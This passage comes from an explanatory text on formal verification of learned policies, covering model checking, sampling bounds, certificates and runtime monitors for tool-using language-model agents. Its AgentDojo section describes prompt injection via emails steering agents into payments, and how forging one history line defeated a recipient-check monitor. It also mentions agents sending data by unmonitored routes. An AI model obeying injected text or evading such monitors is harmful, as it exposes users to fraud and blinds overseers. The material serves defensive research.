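Some of these errors are easy to find by testing the formula on traces that should pass and traces that should fail, or by checking that a policy that obviously breaks the rule gets an unfavourable verdict. Checking the policy of always using dirty energy in the factory would have exposed the mistake with "and". Tests like these can't reveal the problem with the subcontractor, because the model does not contain one. Somebody who knows the purpose of the cap has to notice that the rule covers too little.

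### The policy in the check is the policy that runs

Changing a network's weights can change its action in any state, so a verdict does not automatically apply to a retrained policy. In Gross's taxi experiment, an edit corrected most of the network's mistakes but reduced its probability of obeying the fuel rule from 1 to 0.

Random choices are easier to overlook. PPO usually trains a policy that gives each action a probability and then draws one at random. COOL-MC checks a deterministic policy, which always takes the action the network rates highest. Suppose the network chooses clean energy with probability 0.99 whenever an alert is in force. The deterministic version never breaks the alert rule. If the factory uses the random version, the chance x of breaking the rule before the next all-clear, starting on the evening of an alert, follows from

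x = 0.8 × (0.01 + 0.99x)

This gives x ≈ 0.038, or about one alert in 26. The check should have used the random version, for which the transition probabilities are averages over the actions:

P_π(x, x′) = Σ π(a | x) P(x, a, x′)

The software around the network is also part of the policy. For example, when the network chooses an unavailable action, COOL-MC uses a fixed rule to replace it. A real controller might take the network's second choice instead, and the verdict would not cover that controller.

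Memory causes a different problem, because each state of the chain must also include the contents of the policy's memory. A memory of 20 bits can multiply the number of states by about a million, and an agent whose next action depends on a long conversation uses far more memory than that.

Finally, the deployed policy may observe less than the model assumes. Given a description of the noise in its inputs, a model checker can still analyse a fixed policy by adding those inputs to the state. Finding a good policy or computing a shield is much harder, and Könighofer and colleagues note that computing policies for partially observable environments can be undecidable. In some cases a shield is still possible if it allows only actions that are certain to be safe, though it may block other safe ones.

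In systems as small as the bridge model, the owner can repeat the check after every change. A shield also avoids the problem, because its guarantee holds for any policy, but that guarantee still depends on the model, the labels and the formula.

### The computation finishes

The number of states grows quickly with the number of parts in a system. The model with three bridges has 156,579 states and 4³ = 64 joint actions. With ten possible conditions and four actions per bridge, ten bridges have 10 billion combinations of conditions and about a million joint actions, without counting the year or the budget. Even the chain for a single policy may reach a large share of these combinations, and continuous states cannot be listed.

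Checking a neural network directly is also hard. Corsi and colleagues define the problem as deciding whether any input that meets a given condition makes the network produce an unwanted output. Many networks consist of ReLU neurons, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. If we know which neurons are passing on their input, the network is a linear function, and we can solve the problem quickly with linear programming. But with 64 neurons, there are up to 2⁶⁴ combinations of neurons that could be passing on their input, or about 18 billion billion. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that the problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time.

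There are several ways around these difficulties, each with a different kind of guarantee.

### Sampling runs

Statistical model checking simulates the policy many times and counts the violations. To estimate the probability of a violation to within ε, with a chance of at most δ of being further off, it is enough to take

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

independent runs. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this is 18,445 runs. The number of states does not appear in the formula, so the method works equally well for a small chain and for a simulator with continuous states.

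However, high precision takes many runs, about 1.8 million for an ε of 0.001. In the bridge study, 18,445 runs would have been enough to estimate the 3.55 percent chance of a failure to within one percentage point, but they would have had only a 2 percent chance of including the event that occurs once in about 850,000 runs.

If no run has a violation, we can use a simpler formula, by which we need 2,995 runs to be 95 percent confident that the true probability of a violation is below 0.001. At the same confidence, 100 runs without a violation only rule out rates above about 3 percent. The five policies of Corsi and colleagues that had no collisions in 100 trials had collision rates of 0.21 to 0.62 percent in another measurement.

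The guarantee covers only the conditions that produced the samples. A simulator's errors carry over into its runs. Running the agent outside the simulator avoids those errors, but any violations then occur in the real world. Each run must also end, so a rule about endless behaviour needs a further argument about what happens after the last step.

### Simplifying the system or the policy

Abstraction replaces a continuous system with a finite one. It divides the state space into cells, calculates lower and upper bounds on the probability of moving from each cell to every other cell under each action, and solves the resulting interval MDP for the worst case. If the bounds are correct, the real system satisfies the rule with at least the computed probability. *Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization* (2026) uses this approach and notes that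 PRISM and Storm can already solve such models.

The main limitation is the number of cells. If six numbers describe a robot's state and each number's range is split into 50 parts, there are 50⁶, or about 16 billion, cells. Larger cells reduce this number but widen the intervals, and the guaranteed probability may then be too low to be useful.

One can also simplify the policy instead of the system. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) train a decision tree to imitate a neural network. A tree chooses an action through a series of tests, such as whether the stock is above 4. It therefore divides the state space into a limited number of boxes with one action each, which makes it much easier to analyse than a network. They proved that one of their trees never loses a simplified version of the video game *Pong*. Such a proof applies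 only to the tree, so the tree, not the network it imitates, has to be the policy that runs.

### Checking the network itself

Programs for verifying neural networks are often fast enough in practice for small networks, despite their worst-case running time. Corsi and colleagues use one called Marabou, which is sound (it never declares an unsafe network safe) and complete (it always reaches an answer, given enough time). They trained more than 250 agents on each of two navigation tasks, with average success rates above 90 percent. They analysed hundreds of trained networks and found none that were safe for all inputs.

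This is strong evidence against relying on tests, but the standard is very strict, because a verifier may find an unsafe input that the robot would never encounter. The verifier also examines only one decision at a time, so to prove that a whole run is safe, someone still has to connect the network's decisions to a model of how the robot moves.

### Certificates

A supermartingale certificate proves a bound on risk without listing every state. It is a function h that assigns to each state a number that is never negative. The number must be at least 1 in every bad state, and in every other state x it must satisfy

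Σ P_π(x, x′) h(x′) ≤ h(x)

The expected value of h therefore never rises. Since h is at least 1 in any bad state, the probability of ever reaching a bad state from the start state s₀ is at most h(s₀). The allowances in SC2's shield for a single risk limit work on the same principle.

For example, suppose a reactor is 3 degrees too hot and explodes at 10 degrees. Each minute, it warms by 1 degree with probability 0.25 and cools by 1 degree with probability 0.75, until it is back to normal. Take h(x) = 3^(x − 10), which is 1 at 10 degrees. The expected value after one minute is

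0.25 × 3h(x) + 0.75 × h(x)/3 = h(x)

so h is a valid certificate. The probability of an explosion is at most 3⁻⁷, or about 0.00046. (The exact value is about 0.00044.) The same calculation would work if the limit were a million degrees, because the condition has the same form in every state.

With continuous states, the sum becomes an integral, and the proof must cover infinitely many states. The hard part is finding h. Researchers either choose a general form, such as a polynomial, and solve for its coefficients, or train a second neural network and verify that it meets the conditions. With a second network, the verifier has to handle two networks instead of one. Failing to find a certificate does not prove that the policy is unsafe.

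Most earlier certificates covered only simple rules such as "avoid these states" or "reach the goal without entering them". *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-Regular Verification and Control* (Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) presents a certificate for the product of a system with an LDBA, so it gives probability bounds for any LTL formula. The paper's automatic method requires both the system and the controller to be polynomial, which excludes most neural networks.

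### Agents that act through language and tools

The verified policies are much smaller than a language model. In Gross's study of networks written by language models, the largest environment has 16,496 states and the taxi networks have about 1,600 weights. Qwen3-32B, one of the models that Kamath and colleagues tested, has 32 billion weights, about 20 million times as many. A language model's state also includes the text so far, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different texts of only 1,000 tokens. No one has transition probabilities for what a customer will write or what a website will contain. Corsi and colleagues say it isn't clear how to verify large language models.

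Researchers have therefore started to check such agents' actions rather than the networks that control them. A language-model agent acts through tool calls, which are requests to other software, for example to send an email or issue a refund. These calls form a trace, and a monitor can check the trace against a temporal rule before it allows the next call.

Kamath and colleagues do this with a program called Agent-C. One of its rules requires the agent to identify a customer before opening an order, and to open only orders that belong to that customer. When the language model proposes a call, Agent-C uses a solver to test whether the extended trace would still satisfy the rules. If it would not, the model has to generate a different call. On a benchmark of simulated customer service, conformance with the rules rose from 77.4 to 100 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7 to 100 percent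 for GPT-5. The 100 percent scores are expected, since Agent-C blocks any call that would break the rules. More surprisingly, the share of tasks completed in line with the policy also rose, from 71.8 to 75.2 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1 to 70.6 percent for GPT-5.

Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, translate LTLf rules into DFAs, much like the automaton for the alert rule, and add counters for totals such as tokens used. Their system, ContrAgent, can block a call that would permanently break a rule. It cannot make the agent perform a required action, so if a session ends without that action, ContrAgent can only record a failure. It also checks whether rules contradict each other. On four benchmarks, Xiao and colleagues found it competitive with language models acting as judges, and much faster at checking each call.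 Two of the three authors are affiliated with a company, Sponsio Labs. *VIGIL* (2026) applies similar rules to agent "skills", which are sets of tools with written instructions, and reduces each decision to a single solver query.

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) report a less favourable result in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*. They applied temporal rules to recorded runs from existing security benchmarks, without running any agents. In AgentDojo, one of these benchmarks, an attacker hides instructions in an email or other text that the agent reads. Five general rules require approval before a risky action such as a payment or deletion. The table also shows two narrower rules that check whether the recipient appeared in earlier account or contact data.

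| Runs | Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | five general rules | 70.1% | 29.3% |
| Banking | approval before any payment | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Banking | no payment to an unknown recipient | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| Office work | approval before sending anything | 42.5% | 15.2% |
| Office work | no email to an unknown recipient | 39.2% | 10.9% |

The general rules flag too many harmless runs to be used for blocking, because the recordings contain no approvals. In AgentDojo, the user writes one message at the start and cannot approve anything later. "No payment without approval" therefore amounts to "no payment", and a simple list of forbidden words would work just as well. The narrower rules do use the history and raise fewer false alarms, although this comparison rests on only 25 harmless banking runs and 46 harmless office runs.

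But an attacker can also tamper with the history. Kekatos and colleagues added one line to each run that made the attacker look like a known recipient. This defeated the narrower rule in 94 percent of the banking runs and 99 percent of the office runs that it had flagged. The formula held on the altered trace because the trace falsely labelled the attacker a "known recipient". They then changed the rule to trust a name only if it came in response to a lookup the agent had made. None of the added lines worked after that, and the rule flagged the same attacks and harmless runs as before. An attacker who controls the database behind the lookup could still defeat the rule.

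Monitors of this kind need no model of the customer or the language model, and they still work if the provider retrains the network. But they are reliable only if the labels and formulas are correct and the monitor observes every action. For example, a rule about tool calls does not restrict an agent that has found another way to send data.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to extend formal guarantees to much more capable systems. It combines three parts: a world model that describes how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof that the system meets the specification in that model. The paper argues that critical uses call for a quantitative guarantee because tests cannot cover every situation in which a powerful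 system might cause a disaster. The guarantee may be an upper bound on the probability of harm instead of a promise of no harm.

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that a proof is about symbols, not the physical world. For example, proving that a system will not cause a pandemic would require an accurate model of human biology and detailed data about the present state of the world, and neither exists. He expects AI will not fill these gaps any time soon. His objection is the same as the one about the filter and the missing transition, but on a much larger scale.

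Supporters reply that a world model does not have to be complete. It can be deliberately pessimistic, like the shield's model of the factory, which lets any announcement follow any other. It can also cover a limited area, such as a power grid, if the system can act only there. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency backed this idea with £59 million for a programme called Safeguarded AI, with Dalrymple as its director.

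*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) addresses the possibility that the model is wrong. The paper keeps many possible models of the world, weighted by how well each fits the data, and derives a bound on the risk under the true one. A guard could then reject an action if a plausible model predicts too much danger. The results are theoretical and assume that the true model is among those considered, so the bound may fail if something happens that nobody imagined.

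The disagreement is mainly about which harms can be modelled well enough, and the work on tool-using agents gives some indication. Agent-C can fully enforce "identify the customer before opening an order" because the rule refers only to events in the shop's own software. In the AgentDojo recordings, the logic could express the rules, but the data needed to apply them was missing or could be forged. A rule such as "never help anyone build a biological weapon" is harder still to enforce, because it depends on people's intentions and on later events in laboratories that no monitor can observe.
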